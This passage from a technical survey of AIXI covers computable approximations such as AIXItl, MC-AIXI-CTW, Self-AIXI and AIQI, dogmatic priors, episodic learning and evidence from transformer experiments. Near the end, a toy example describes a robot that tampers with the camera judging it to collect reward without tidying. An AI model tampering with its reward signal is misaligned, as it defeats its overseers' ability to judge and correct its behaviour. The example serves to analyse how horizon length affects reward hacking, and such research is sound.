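An agent that predicts its own actions can also plan with a shallower search, an idea the paper takes from an earlier agent called Self-AIXI. The agent searches k steps ahead and relies on these predictions for everything after that. Once the predictions reflect k-step planning, searching another k steps amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on. The paper shows that, under additional assumptions about the mixture, the agent's behaviour approaches that of a planner with an infinite horizon for any k, even k = 1.

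## Computable versions and the horizons they use, 2000 to 2026

Near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, which means a program's guesses eventually settle on the agent's choices, but no general method can detect when they have. An agent on a real computer has to stop computing and act. Since 2000, researchers have designed versions of AIXI that consider fewer programs, search less of the tree of futures, or replace the search with predictions.

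### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, dates from his first work on AIXI. It runs every program for choosing actions that is at most l bits long, for at most t computing steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the average reward it will earn under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

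AIXItl considers a program only if it has found a formal proof that the program never overestimates its own value. Without this check, AIXItl would always choose a useless program that gave the largest possible estimate every time. It searches for these proofs once, before its first action, up to a chosen proof length. If a program that passed the check later runs out of time, AIXItl counts its estimate as 0, which can't be too high as long as rewards are non-negative.

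The restriction applies to policies. The universal mixture and the lifetime are unchanged, but they now appear only in the statement that must be proved. A program may search ahead, follow a fixed rule or do anything else that fits into t steps. Because it is allowed to understate its value, it can calculate the value it claims from a few likely futures and ignore the rest.

Hutter says the computing time per action is of order t × 2^l. For l = 100, there are up to 2^100 programs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If each runs for one second, a single action takes about 4 × 10^22 years on one processor. A hundred bits is less than 13 bytes, which is too short for most useful programs. Even with l = 30, each action would take 34 years.

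Hutter describes AIXItl as more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on length and time. This means that after any history, AIXItl's guaranteed reward is at least as high as that of every program that meets the limits and has a proof of its guarantee. AIXItl may still earn less than one of those programs. Suppose one program would earn 0.9 per step but has a proven guarantee of only 0.3, while another would earn 0.5 and has a proven guarantee of 0.5. AIXItl follows the second. It ignores any program without a sufficiently short proof, however well that program would play. The guarantees also refer to average reward under the universal mixture, so a rejected program may do better in the actual environment.

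AIXItl takes up to 2^l times as long as the agents it outperforms. Hutter says the best conceivable result would be an agent that needs only time t and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with that time limit, but that such an agent might not exist.

### Programs that always answer

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) removes the limit on program length. Its agent models environments with programs in a language where every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus (a simple formal language for functions). Such a language can simulate any Turing machine run under a fixed time limit, so the agent can model every environment that limits on both time and length would allow.

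The agent has to sum over infinitely many programs, but Katayama proves that a program can compute the value of every action to any required precision. It can do this because long programs have little weight and the agent never waits on a program that fails to answer. He avoids exact ties by choosing the last digits of the programs' weights at random. Two different actions then have equal values with probability 0, so the agent can compute its exact choice with probability 1.

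His agent keeps a finite horizon, which may change from step to step. If the future were endless but discounted, the agent could still compute near-optimal actions by planning only as far as the effective horizon. The main restriction is on the environments it can consider, because no language in which every program returns an output can express all computable environments that never end. For example, an environment that runs a copy of the agent and rewards the agent only for acting differently from the copy is computable, but the language cannot express it.

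### How MC-AIXI-CTW learns

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Four of the five authors also wrote a shorter conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), and the full version appeared in a journal in 2011. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal mixture with context-tree weighting, a prediction method known from data compression, and replaces expectimax with a search that samples possible futures.

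Context-tree weighting writes each percept as a string of bits and predicts every bit from the bits just before it. Each model in its mixture is a tree that determines which recent bits matter. One small tree, for example, distinguishes three contexts: the last bit was 1, the last bit was 0 after a 1, or the last bit was 0 after another 0. The model keeps separate counts for each context. If a context has so far led to a zeros and b ones, the model gives the next 1 a probability of

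(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

After one zero and three ones, this is 0.7. The agent's actions are part of the context, but the model doesn't predict them.

Larger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in the Solomonoff prior. If trees can be at most three bits deep, the small tree above takes five bits to describe and has a weight of 1/32. There are 26 trees of depth 3 or less, and about 10^181 of depth 10 or less. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. Even so, the method computes the exact weighted sum over all trees in time proportional to the depth, without listing them. At each node it averages two probabilities for the data seen there. One ignores all earlier bits, and the other is the product of the probabilities at the two branches below.

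The mixture contains only environments whose next percept depends on a fixed number of recent bits, by a rule that doesn't change over time. This can be a severe limit. In the largest test, a version of the video game Pacman, each step takes 26 bits, so a depth of 96 bits covers fewer than four steps of history. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. In return, all the mixture's probabilities are computable and add up to 1, so it contains no environments that may end.

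### How MC-AIXI-CTW searches

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures with its learned model and builds a search tree from them. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current history, follow the existing tree down to its edge.
2. Add a new node there.
3. Continue with random actions until the search horizon of m steps.
4. Add the total reward to the averages of all nodes on the path.

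Inside the tree, the search has to try promising actions often without neglecting the others. It picks the action with the highest score

average reward ÷ (m × range of rewards) + C × √(ln T / Tₐ),

where T is the number of visits to the node, Tₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant. With C = 1, an action with a scaled average of 0.5 after 100 tries scores about 0.72. An alternative with an average of 0.4 after only four tries scores about 1.48, so the search tries it next.

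As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for m steps. With few simulations, the search leaves out most of the tree. In one test, the agent moved around a 4×4 grid with four actions and two possible percepts, looking 12 steps ahead. The full tree had 8^12 leaves, or about 69 billion, but the agent did nearly as well as possible with 500 simulations per move.

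The horizon also affects how accurately the agent can estimate values. Veness and colleagues prove a bound on the total squared error of its estimates over its lifetime, for environments that its model class covers. The bound grows with the cube of the horizon but only with the logarithm of the lifetime. Part of the cubic growth occurs because a longer horizon allows larger sums of reward. Divided by the square of the largest possible sum, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon.

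AIXI would plan for its whole remaining lifetime and explore whenever it expected the information to bring more reward than exploring would lose. Veness and colleagues found this infeasible even with sampling, so they used a horizon of fixed length that moves forward with the agent. Such a horizon is usually too short to make exploration worthwhile, so they made the agent act at random with a slowly declining probability while it was learning. In tic-tac-toe, it still acted at random about 61% of the time after half a million steps.

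### Test results

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and on Pacman, which is far larger. The table shows what the agent needed to play the small ones optimally or nearly optimally. The horizons are the ones used during learning. The last two columns give average reward per step over 5,000 steps without exploration.

| Problem | Horizon | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Tree search | Random continuation |
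|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
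| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last column comes from a simpler planner that used the same model, horizon and number of simulations but built no tree. It tried each first action many times, then chose later actions at random. It did almost as well on most problems. Veness and colleagues suggest that performance on their modest test problems depends less on planning several steps than on learning an accurate model. Since both planners looked equally far ahead, the comparison measures the benefit of choosing later actions well, not the benefit of a longer horizon.

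The extended tiger problem is the clear exception. The agent sits on a chair in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. It can listen for the tiger only while seated and open a door only after standing up. Listening helps only if the agent then stands up and opens the right door, a sequence that random continuations rarely include.

Pacman has about 10^60 states, and nobody knows the best policy for the tested version, in which the player sees only its surroundings. With a horizon of four steps and 500 simulations per move during learning, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

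Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and reported that it matched or beat both wherever they could run them. They had to write their own implementation of U-Tree and make many of its design choices, so the U-Tree comparison depends partly on how well they tuned it.

### Faster code in 2026

Noah (2026) announced a new version of MC-AIXI-CTW, part of a program library called Infotheory, in a March mailing-list post titled *Even better Open-source AIT Software*. The post claims that this version runs 70 to 140 times as fast as PyAIXI, a Python version, and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as a reference version in C++, and that it uses less memory than both in every configuration tested. These are the developer's own measurements, on a single processor thread. The post says the exact steps for reproducing them are public but cites no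 independent check.

The rewards didn't improve in the same way. The new version earned less than both older ones in six of the 18 trials, more than both in five, and an amount between the two in seven.

If the agent searches the whole tree, a faster program can search only slightly deeper. With two actions and two percepts, a program that is 140 times as fast can search less than four steps further in the same time. Sampling eases this limit because the time needed for one simulation grows only in proportion to its length, but a deeper tree also has more branches that the samples may miss.

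### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

Expectimax assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step, and it has to search for those actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its later actions from its past behaviour. It uses one mixture over environments and another over policies. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as predicted. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, and that choice becomes evidence about its own policy.

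The two-button machine from the expectimax discussion shows how this can work. Pressing A first is worth 1.1, and pressing B first is worth 1.2, but only if the agent presses B again after B has given a reward. Suppose the agent knows the machine, plays the two-press game repeatedly and predicts that it will press B again with probability p. It values pressing B first at 1 + 0.2p, so it prefers B only if p is above one half.

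If p starts at 0.3, the agent values B at 1.06 and presses A. If it pressed B and was rewarded, it would press B again, since the second press requires no planning. But it never reaches that situation, so it never corrects its prediction. Occasional random actions solve the problem. Each time the agent presses B first and is rewarded, it observes itself pressing B again, and p rises. Once p is above one half, the agent chooses B first without having searched for the best second press.

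Self-AIXI still needs an expected value over the whole future, but it no longer has to take a maximum at each later step, which makes the value much easier to estimate. If values lie between 0 and 1, about 18,500 sampled futures give an estimate within 0.01 of the true average with at least 95% probability. This number doesn't depend on how many futures there are or how long they last, although each sample has to be as long as the horizon. Sampling also requires a mixture that a program can draw samples from, and the universal mixture isn't one.

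*A Model-Free Universal AI* reports Cole Wyeth's criticism that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. The paper adds random exploration at a constant rate and proves, without those assumptions, that the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value. How small ε can be depends on the exploration rate. The result still requires the mixture over policies to contain the agent's own policy.

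### AIQI: predicting returns

The same paper, from February 2026, introduces AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. AIQI predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action instead of modeling its environment, so it needs neither a search tree nor simulated futures. The paper presents AIQI as the first agent without an environment model to be proven near-optimal in such general environments.

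The quantity it predicts is the return over the next H steps,

R = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) rₜ₊ₕ₋₁),

where the last reward is the one H − 1 steps after t. AIQI rounds this number down to a multiple of 1/M, so there are only M possible results. With M = 10, for example, a return of 0.437 becomes 0.4.

At each step, AIQI uses the history to predict the probability of every rounded return for each available action. It estimates an action's value as the average of these returns, weighted by their probabilities. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

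The predictor has to learn from past returns, but the latest ones aren't known yet. Suppose H is 3 and the agent is about to act at step 10. The return for step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, and the agent hasn't received the last two. The return for step 8 is also incomplete, because it depends on the reward at step 10. The latest complete return is the one for step 7, which depends only on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9.

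AIQI therefore inserts returns into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. With N = 3, the predictor for step 10 uses a history that includes the returns for steps 1, 4 and 7. A different predictor handles step 11, using the returns for steps 2, 5 and 8, and a third handles step 12. The first predictor is used again at step 13, when the return for step 10 is complete. In general there are N predictors, and each learns from one Nth of the returns. Each is a mixture of models and gives more weight to those that have predicted earlier returns well.

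These predictions describe what happens if the agent takes an action and then keeps behaving as it does now. As the agent learns to choose better actions, its returns improve, and the predictors learn the new returns. Reinforcement learning researchers call this alternation policy iteration. AIQI spreads it over the agent's whole lifetime instead of computing it before each move.

### What the theorem on AIQI requires

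The paper proves that for any ε above 0, suitable settings make AIQI's value eventually stay within ε of the best achievable value, with probability 1. AIQI can do this because it never stops exploring, whereas no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do it for all computable environments if ε is below 1/4. Like other asymptotic guarantees, this one ignores irreversible mistakes, which constant random exploration makes more likely.

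The main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that the predictors' mixtures include the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own policy and therefore on the predictors themselves. A reflective oracle provides a class that meets this condition, as it does in games between learning agents. The resulting agent is not computable, so this form of AIQI removes the planner but keeps the uncomputable part of learning.

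The theorem also requires a bounded horizon. The paper extends it from geometric discounting to discount functions that decline at least as fast as a geometric one, which leaves out quadratic discounting. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the paper's conditions lead to the following settings:

- returns over H = 917 steps,
- M = 10,000 possible values for the rounded return,
- a random action about once in 10,000 steps,
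- N = 1,307 separate predictors.

A planner that knows its environment would need to look only 230 steps ahead for the same tolerance, because it cuts off the future once. AIQI ignores all rewards after step H in every prediction. If these rewards carry a share η of the total weight, each prediction can be too low by up to η. When the agent compares two actions, both estimates may have this error, so a wrong choice can lose up to 2η. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted sum of a repeated loss is 100 times that loss, so the total loss from truncation can reach 200η. Keeping it below 0.02 requires η to be at most 0.0001, which takes 917 steps.

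The proof in effect divides the permitted loss of 0.1 into five parts of 0.02. Three of these limit the losses from truncating the return, rounding it and exploring at random. The fourth covers what the agent could gain by following a better plan for longer than the period analysed in the proof, and the fifth covers prediction errors that remain after long learning.

### Where the work of planning goes

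AIQI decides quickly because it relies on its experience for the results that a planner would calculate. With 1,307 predictors, each receives at most 765 returns in the first million steps. A planner with an environment model can learn from every percept and then work out the consequences of plans it has never tried.

The paper gives an example of what AIQI misses when it learns from another agent's history. Each game lasts several steps. In round numbers, the player gets 1 for choosing action 1 throughout, 0.2 for starting with any other action, and nothing for starting with action 1 and then deviating. The other agent often starts with action 1 but completes the sequence in only 10% of those games. From this history, AIQI correctly learns that starting with action 1 has earned an average of 0.1, so it prefers another action worth 0.2. An agent that learned the rules could work out that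 choosing action 1 throughout earns 1. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies covers AIXI-type agents in such cases, and the paper proves that no similar guarantee holds for AIQI.

When AIQI learns from its own actions, it eventually finds the better plan through random exploration, but the proof allows for an enormous delay. With the settings above, the proof has to rule out better plans that last 391 steps. If there are two actions, random exploration alone guarantees only that a particular sequence of 391 actions has a probability of at least about 10^(−1,682). The proof's guarantee therefore starts only once the predictors' overall error is about that small, so that they can't be badly wrong even about such a rare sequence.

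The size of an expectimax tree and the learning accuracy required in this proof both grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proof shows that this accuracy is sufficient, but it doesn't estimate how long AIQI needs in practice. In many environments, worse plans earn the same early rewards as good ones, so an agent can improve step by step. But if only one long sequence of actions leads to any reward, an agent without a model or prior knowledge of the sequence has to find it by chance.

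### Experiments with AIQI

To test the idea, the paper combines AIQI with context-tree weighting and compares the result, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW. The test problems are biased rock-paper-scissors with a horizon of 4 steps, Kuhn poker with 2 and the 4×4 grid with 12. Returns have 9 or 13 possible values. The number of predictors equals the horizon, which is fewer than the theorem requires, so its guarantee doesn't apply to these runs.

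Over eight runs per problem, AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. It gained much more experience in that time because it didn't search before each action. The runs lasted 100,000 steps for AIQI-CTW and 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW.

The comparison gave MC-AIXI-CTW less computation and experience than it needs for its best results. It used 200 simulations per move in rock-paper-scissors and 40 on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had needed 5,000 and 500. In Kuhn poker they had needed five million steps of experience, 500 times as many as in the new test. According to the paper, the runs were shorter and used fewer simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable, and MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. The results therefore favour AIQI-CTW when computing time is scarce, but don't show that it would win with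 the same amount of experience.

Noah reports that Infotheory's AIQI-CTW processes steps 5 to 10 times as fast as its MC-AIXI-CTW and uses less memory. This result from separately written code supports the claim about speed, though again only by the developer's own account. The paper's three test problems have horizons of at most 12 steps, so its experiments don't show how well return prediction works over the hundreds of steps that a discount factor of 0.99 requires.

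## What the ideal says about practical agents

Researchers who design computable versions of AIXI treat the original as the standard to approach. One argument for this standard is that AIXI has the highest possible score on a general measure of intelligence. Critics reply that the score depends on an arbitrary choice of prior, and that practical agents face a different problem from the one AIXI solves.

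### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average success across environments, with simpler environments counting more. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν in AIXI's class,

where w(ν) is the environment's weight in the universal mixture and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν at the start of the agent's life. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this form. The original covered only computable environments that never end, and had no explicit discounting.

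The score equals the policy's value in the universal mixture. AIXI maximises this value by definition, so no agent can score higher.

A policy can score higher than another even if it does worse in the more probable environment, as the earlier example with actions L and R shows. Suppose the class contains only the two environments from that example, with weights 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent lives for four steps. Always playing L earns 0.6 per step in both environments, for a score of 0.6. Trying R first earns 0.45 per step in the first environment and 1 in the second, for a score of 0.63.

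No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments in the class always give a reward of 1 and others always give 0. A computable agent can't reach the maximum, but Leike and Hutter prove that it can get arbitrarily close with only a table of AIXI's early actions, since discounting makes the later ones unimportant. If the discount factor is 0.99, the first 459 steps are enough to get within 0.01 of the maximum. With two possible percepts, the table for those steps has about 10^138 entries, and the proof gives no way to fill them in.

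*From AGI to ASI* uses the measure to place machines on a single scale. It describes human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AIXI is at the top of the scale. The scale is informal, and the paper uses the measure only to explain what it means for one system to be more generally intelligent than another.

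AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training method, or between a trained network and an AIXI that has had the same training data. A specialised system may beat AIXI on any particular set of tests, since AIXI is only best on average over the whole class of environments.

Some programs approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing time. But according to *From AGI to ASI*, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains in intelligence. For example, each extra bit of permitted program length doubles AIXItl's computing time. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine.

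### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

The weights in the universal mixture depend on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, this choice changes the error bounds only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that it can completely change how AIXI behaves.

Their construction can be applied to the example in which L gives 0.6 per step and R may give 1. It starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent plays L, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent plays R, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so ν belongs to AIXI's class. The new mixture is

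ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ,

where ε is a small number, here 0.1. This is still a universal mixture, like the one in the proof about the halting problem. Relative to each other, ν now has 10/11 of the weight and ξ has 1/11.

Suppose the agent has played L for long enough that its expected reward from L under ξ is about 0.6 per step. Continuing with L is then worth about 0.6 under ξ′ as well, since ν and ξ make the same predictions about L. Playing R is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, under ξ′, and AIXI therefore plays L.

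The weights stay at 10 to 1 while the agent plays L, so the same comparison recurs at every later step. After a million steps, AIXI still expects R to lead to endless punishment, even if R would give a reward of 1 every time.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any ε above zero, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected value under ξ stays above ε. They call such a mixture a dogmatic prior.

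More computation wouldn't fix this, because the theorem applies to an agent that already has unlimited computation. AIXI correctly calculates that, given its weights, R is worth at most 0.09. More experience with L wouldn't help either, because AIXI could distinguish ν from ξ only by playing R.

A longer horizon can even make AIXI perform worse. Suppose the agent guesses bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and a dogmatic prior favours a policy that gets every third bit right. A far-sighted AIXI expects about 1/3 per step from following this policy and at most 0.09 from deviating, so it follows the policy and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. Leike and Hutter note that an agent with a one-step horizon avoids this problem. When it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so it has nothing to lose by deviating.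 If it then guesses correctly, the reward rules out ν.

The same change of prior has little effect on a pure predictor. Since ξ′ gives every sequence at least a twentieth of the probability that ξ gives it, the predictor's total logarithmic loss grows by at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however long the sequence.

If AIXI has a finite lifetime of m steps, a suitable machine can make every policy optimal. Each program on this machine begins with an m-bit key that reverses some of the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. All keys have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. AIXI therefore expects the same rewards from every policy. If its lifetime extends beyond m steps, its actions after step m matter again.

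An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure when the measure uses another machine's weights. For a suitable machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Pareto optimality can't single out AIXI either, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's full class of environments. For any policy and any rival to it, some environment punishes the rival forever once the two differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

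### Can background knowledge settle the choice of machine?

There is no accepted definition of a natural machine, so we have no agreed way to exclude the machines in these proofs as unnatural. Requiring short translation programs between a candidate and a reference machine doesn't solve this, because we would still need a way to choose the reference machine.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a predictor has access to, which they call its information vantage point. Programs may consult this information, which could include a snapshot of the web. The full text of *Hamlet* is then a simple string for a predictor with a copy of the play, because a short program can point to it. If a better universal machine is available, the vantage point also includes a description of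 that machine.

It has been proved that another predictor can beat this form of Solomonoff induction by at most the information about the data that the other predictor's code contains and the vantage point lacks, up to a constant. This supports Solomonoff induction as a standard for prediction, but the result doesn't seem to extend to AIXI. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 increases a predictor's loss by only 4.3 bits, and a guarantee that holds only up to a constant can't rule out a change that small.

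Background data can help more directly. If a trainer chose the agent's first actions and one of them was R, any reward above 0 would rule out ν. *From AGI to ASI* likewise suggests that collecting data from many relevant sources may be the practical remedy for an arbitrary choice of machine. But such data can only correct beliefs about the actions it covers, and a prior may be dogmatic about the others.

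### AIXI and a learner with a bounded horizon

Reinforcement learning systems often train in episodes. Each episode has a limited number of steps, after which the environment returns to a starting state and the learner tries again.

| | AIXI | Learner trained in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One continuous life | Many separate attempts |
| Mistakes | Can be permanent | Cost at most the rest of the episode |
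| Rewards that count | All future rewards, by weight | Rewards in the current episode |
| Grounds for trust | Highest average reward under its prior | Proofs for simple environments, tests for complex ones |

Resets make the choice between heaven and hell easy. Without them, an agent that considers both arrangements equally likely has a 50% chance of losing all future reward, however well it calculates. If the environment resets after each of 100 episodes, the agent chooses at random in the first, learns which choice is right, and chooses correctly in the other 99, for an expected average reward of 0.995.

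Traps, situations the agent can't leave, also change how much an agent can lose by exploring. Suppose each exploratory action has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a trap. An agent with a single life has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 such actions, whereas an episodic learner would lose the rest of about one episode. An agent that explores forever at this risk will eventually be trapped, but it may still count as asymptotically optimal.

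Textbook guarantees often assume that the environment is ergodic, which avoids the problem by making every mistake recoverable. This assumption also removes the threat in the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter note that ergodic Markov decision processes are an exception to their result if the effective horizon grows without limit, as in Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies.

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation, objects that the ergodic assumption leaves out the central question of how a system should generalise around catastrophic traps. A deployed agent may get no second attempt. AIXI's definition covers environments with traps, but it doesn't make them safe. Until AIXI encounters a trap, it can rely only on its prior and indirect evidence. A prior that gives too little weight to the danger lets AIXI walk into the trap, and a dogmatic prior makes it avoid harmless actions forever.

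If an agent counts rewards only within the current episode, its planning problem has a last step, which makes the problem decidable even with hidden states. The agent has no reason to gather information that is useful only in later episodes, so its training method has to make it explore. By contrast, AIXI includes the later benefits of information in the value of every action.

Neither kind of agent has a guarantee that is both strong and practical. AIXI is optimal, but no computer can finish its calculation. Some efficient algorithms have proven guarantees for small environments with visible states, but these don't cover complex tasks such as writing software. AIXI Labs points out that artificial intelligence has traditionally used learned heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. *From AGI to ASI* makes a similar point about chess, where extra computing power for naive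 search doesn't produce strong play. That takes better ways to search, such as learned estimates of a position's value.

### Do capable agents converge towards AIXI?

The founders of AIXI Labs, Aram Ebtekar and Cole Wyeth, believe that reinforcement learning agents that have long horizons and never stop learning converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They say this claim needs more rigour, and they are unsure how the agents would converge and how closely they would match the ideal. Their open questions include how an agent should reason about itself as it improves, and how limits on computation affect its preference for simple explanations.

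They think AIXI is worth studying even without a proof of convergence, because the problem of making a superintelligence safe arises only for highly general agents, and today's AI systems already resemble AIXI more than they resemble textbook reinforcement learning methods. Wyeth provisionally defends the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problem. The organisation plans to develop safety mechanisms for variants of AIXI and then transfer them to agents based on language models.

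A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that one can define a series of agents that converge to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that AI systems trained with popular methods will converge to it as they become more capable.

The objection concerns reward, which AIXI's definition treats simply as the quantity to maximise, but which developers use in practice to signal the behaviour they want. Whether maximising reward produces that behaviour can depend on the horizon. In a toy example not taken from the discussion, a robot gets 0.9 per step for keeping a room tidy, as judged by a camera. It could instead spend 50 steps without reward tampering with the camera, then get 1 per step without tidying.

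Tidying earns 90 in an episode of 100 steps and 900 in one of 1,000, while tampering earns 50 and 950. The two are equal at 500 steps. If the episode never ends and rewards are discounted geometrically, tampering is worth 0.61 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.95 at 0.999, compared with 0.9 for tidying, so only the more patient robot tampers. The robot understands the camera equally well in every case. A short horizon keeps the reward useful as a signal because tampering takes too long to earn more than tidying.

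The commenter argues that this is why developers have settled on training in two stages. They first pretrain a model on a large dataset, then apply reinforcement learning in episodes, with a fairly secure source of reward. Episodes make it easier to judge what deserves a reward, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. The commenter expects developers to lengthen the horizon or broaden the tasks only if reward still works as a signal. On this view, a better framework would be an assistance game, in which the agent has to find out what a person wants and help achieve it.

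The team's replies in the discussion address other comments. In one, the team calls language models the best known approximation to AIXI and describes the project as an attempt to develop the theory behind them. In another, it says the organisation won't advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything advocate against it. These replies don't answer the objection, since a model can approximate AIXI's predictions without pursuing reward over an endless future.

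The two sides disagree more about which agents developers will build than about AIXI. The founders' claim is about long-horizon agents that never stop learning, and the commenter doubts that current practice leads to such agents. The claim presupposes continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and *From AGI to ASI* lists all three among the weaknesses of today's models.

### Evidence from trained sequence models

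Experiments can test part of the claim by comparing a trained network with an ideal predictor. Most such experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained transformers on sequences from known families of random sources, with new parameters for every sequence. They compared each network with the exact Bayesian predictor, which is given the family but not the parameters and averages over all possible parameter values. No predictor can do better on such data on average.

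In one of the harder tests, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values that changed independently. Each sequence used a different one of about 21 trillion possible assignments of symbols to pairs. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor lost 0.038 bits per symbol compared with a predictor given the parameters. Eight-layer transformers lost 0.040 bits. Two-layer transformers with less training lost 0.134 to 0.143 bits, slightly more than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs.

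The networks also reproduced the exact predictor's failures. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a similar source with 64 symbols and a fixed assignment, then shuffled the symbols in the test without indicating the change to the network. None of the exact predictor's hypotheses fits the shuffled data, so part of its loss remains however long the sequence is. In one setting, the exact predictor lost 2.30 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer lost 2.31.

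These families are far smaller than the set of all programs. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues came closer to Solomonoff's setting by training networks on the output of random programs with a time limit. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), transformers predicted this output better than the other networks tested, but did worse on sequence lengths they hadn't seen in training. Later work attributes this weakness to how the networks represent positions in a sequence.

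Wan and Mei make a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). They build programs from a trained language model and add up the programs' weights, as in the Solomonoff prior. The total can't exceed the prior, because the prior includes these programs and others, and they argue that it approaches the prior as the model's loss falls. They also found that models improved more when fine-tuned on examples they had predicted badly. That fits a Bayesian account, but many other learning methods would also gain more from such examples.

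Others deny that low loss shows a model is approximating Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that minimising prediction error doesn't by itself create a mixture over programs, since the result also depends on the network's design and on who selected the training data. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) likewise finds no general mathematical equivalence between the two methods. Ebtekar and colleagues consider the evidence for an approximation promising but preliminary, and note that for any computable predictor, another that takes about as long to run can do better by an unlimited amount on some sequence.

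All these experiments test prediction. The networks don't choose actions or receive rewards, and the data don't depend on their output. Even a very accurate predictor may be a poor guide to action, as the dogmatic prior shows. An average gap of 0.005 bits per symbol adds up to about 5 bits over 1,024 symbols, which is more than the 4.3 bits that this prior can add to a predictor's total loss. Measuring total loss to that accuracy therefore couldn't rule out beliefs that would stop an agent from ever exploring.

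*From AGI to ASI* suggests that a general agent could combine a widely trained predictor with explicit planning. It leaves open how far current agent software for language models does this, and how far models learn to plan implicitly during reinforcement learning. To test planning, an experimenter would have to let the system act and then compare its choices with the best ones. In the example with L and R, the ideal agent plays L if it has two steps left and tries R if it has four. A system that plans in the same way should switch its first action from L to R when the experimenter changes only the number of steps, from two to four.
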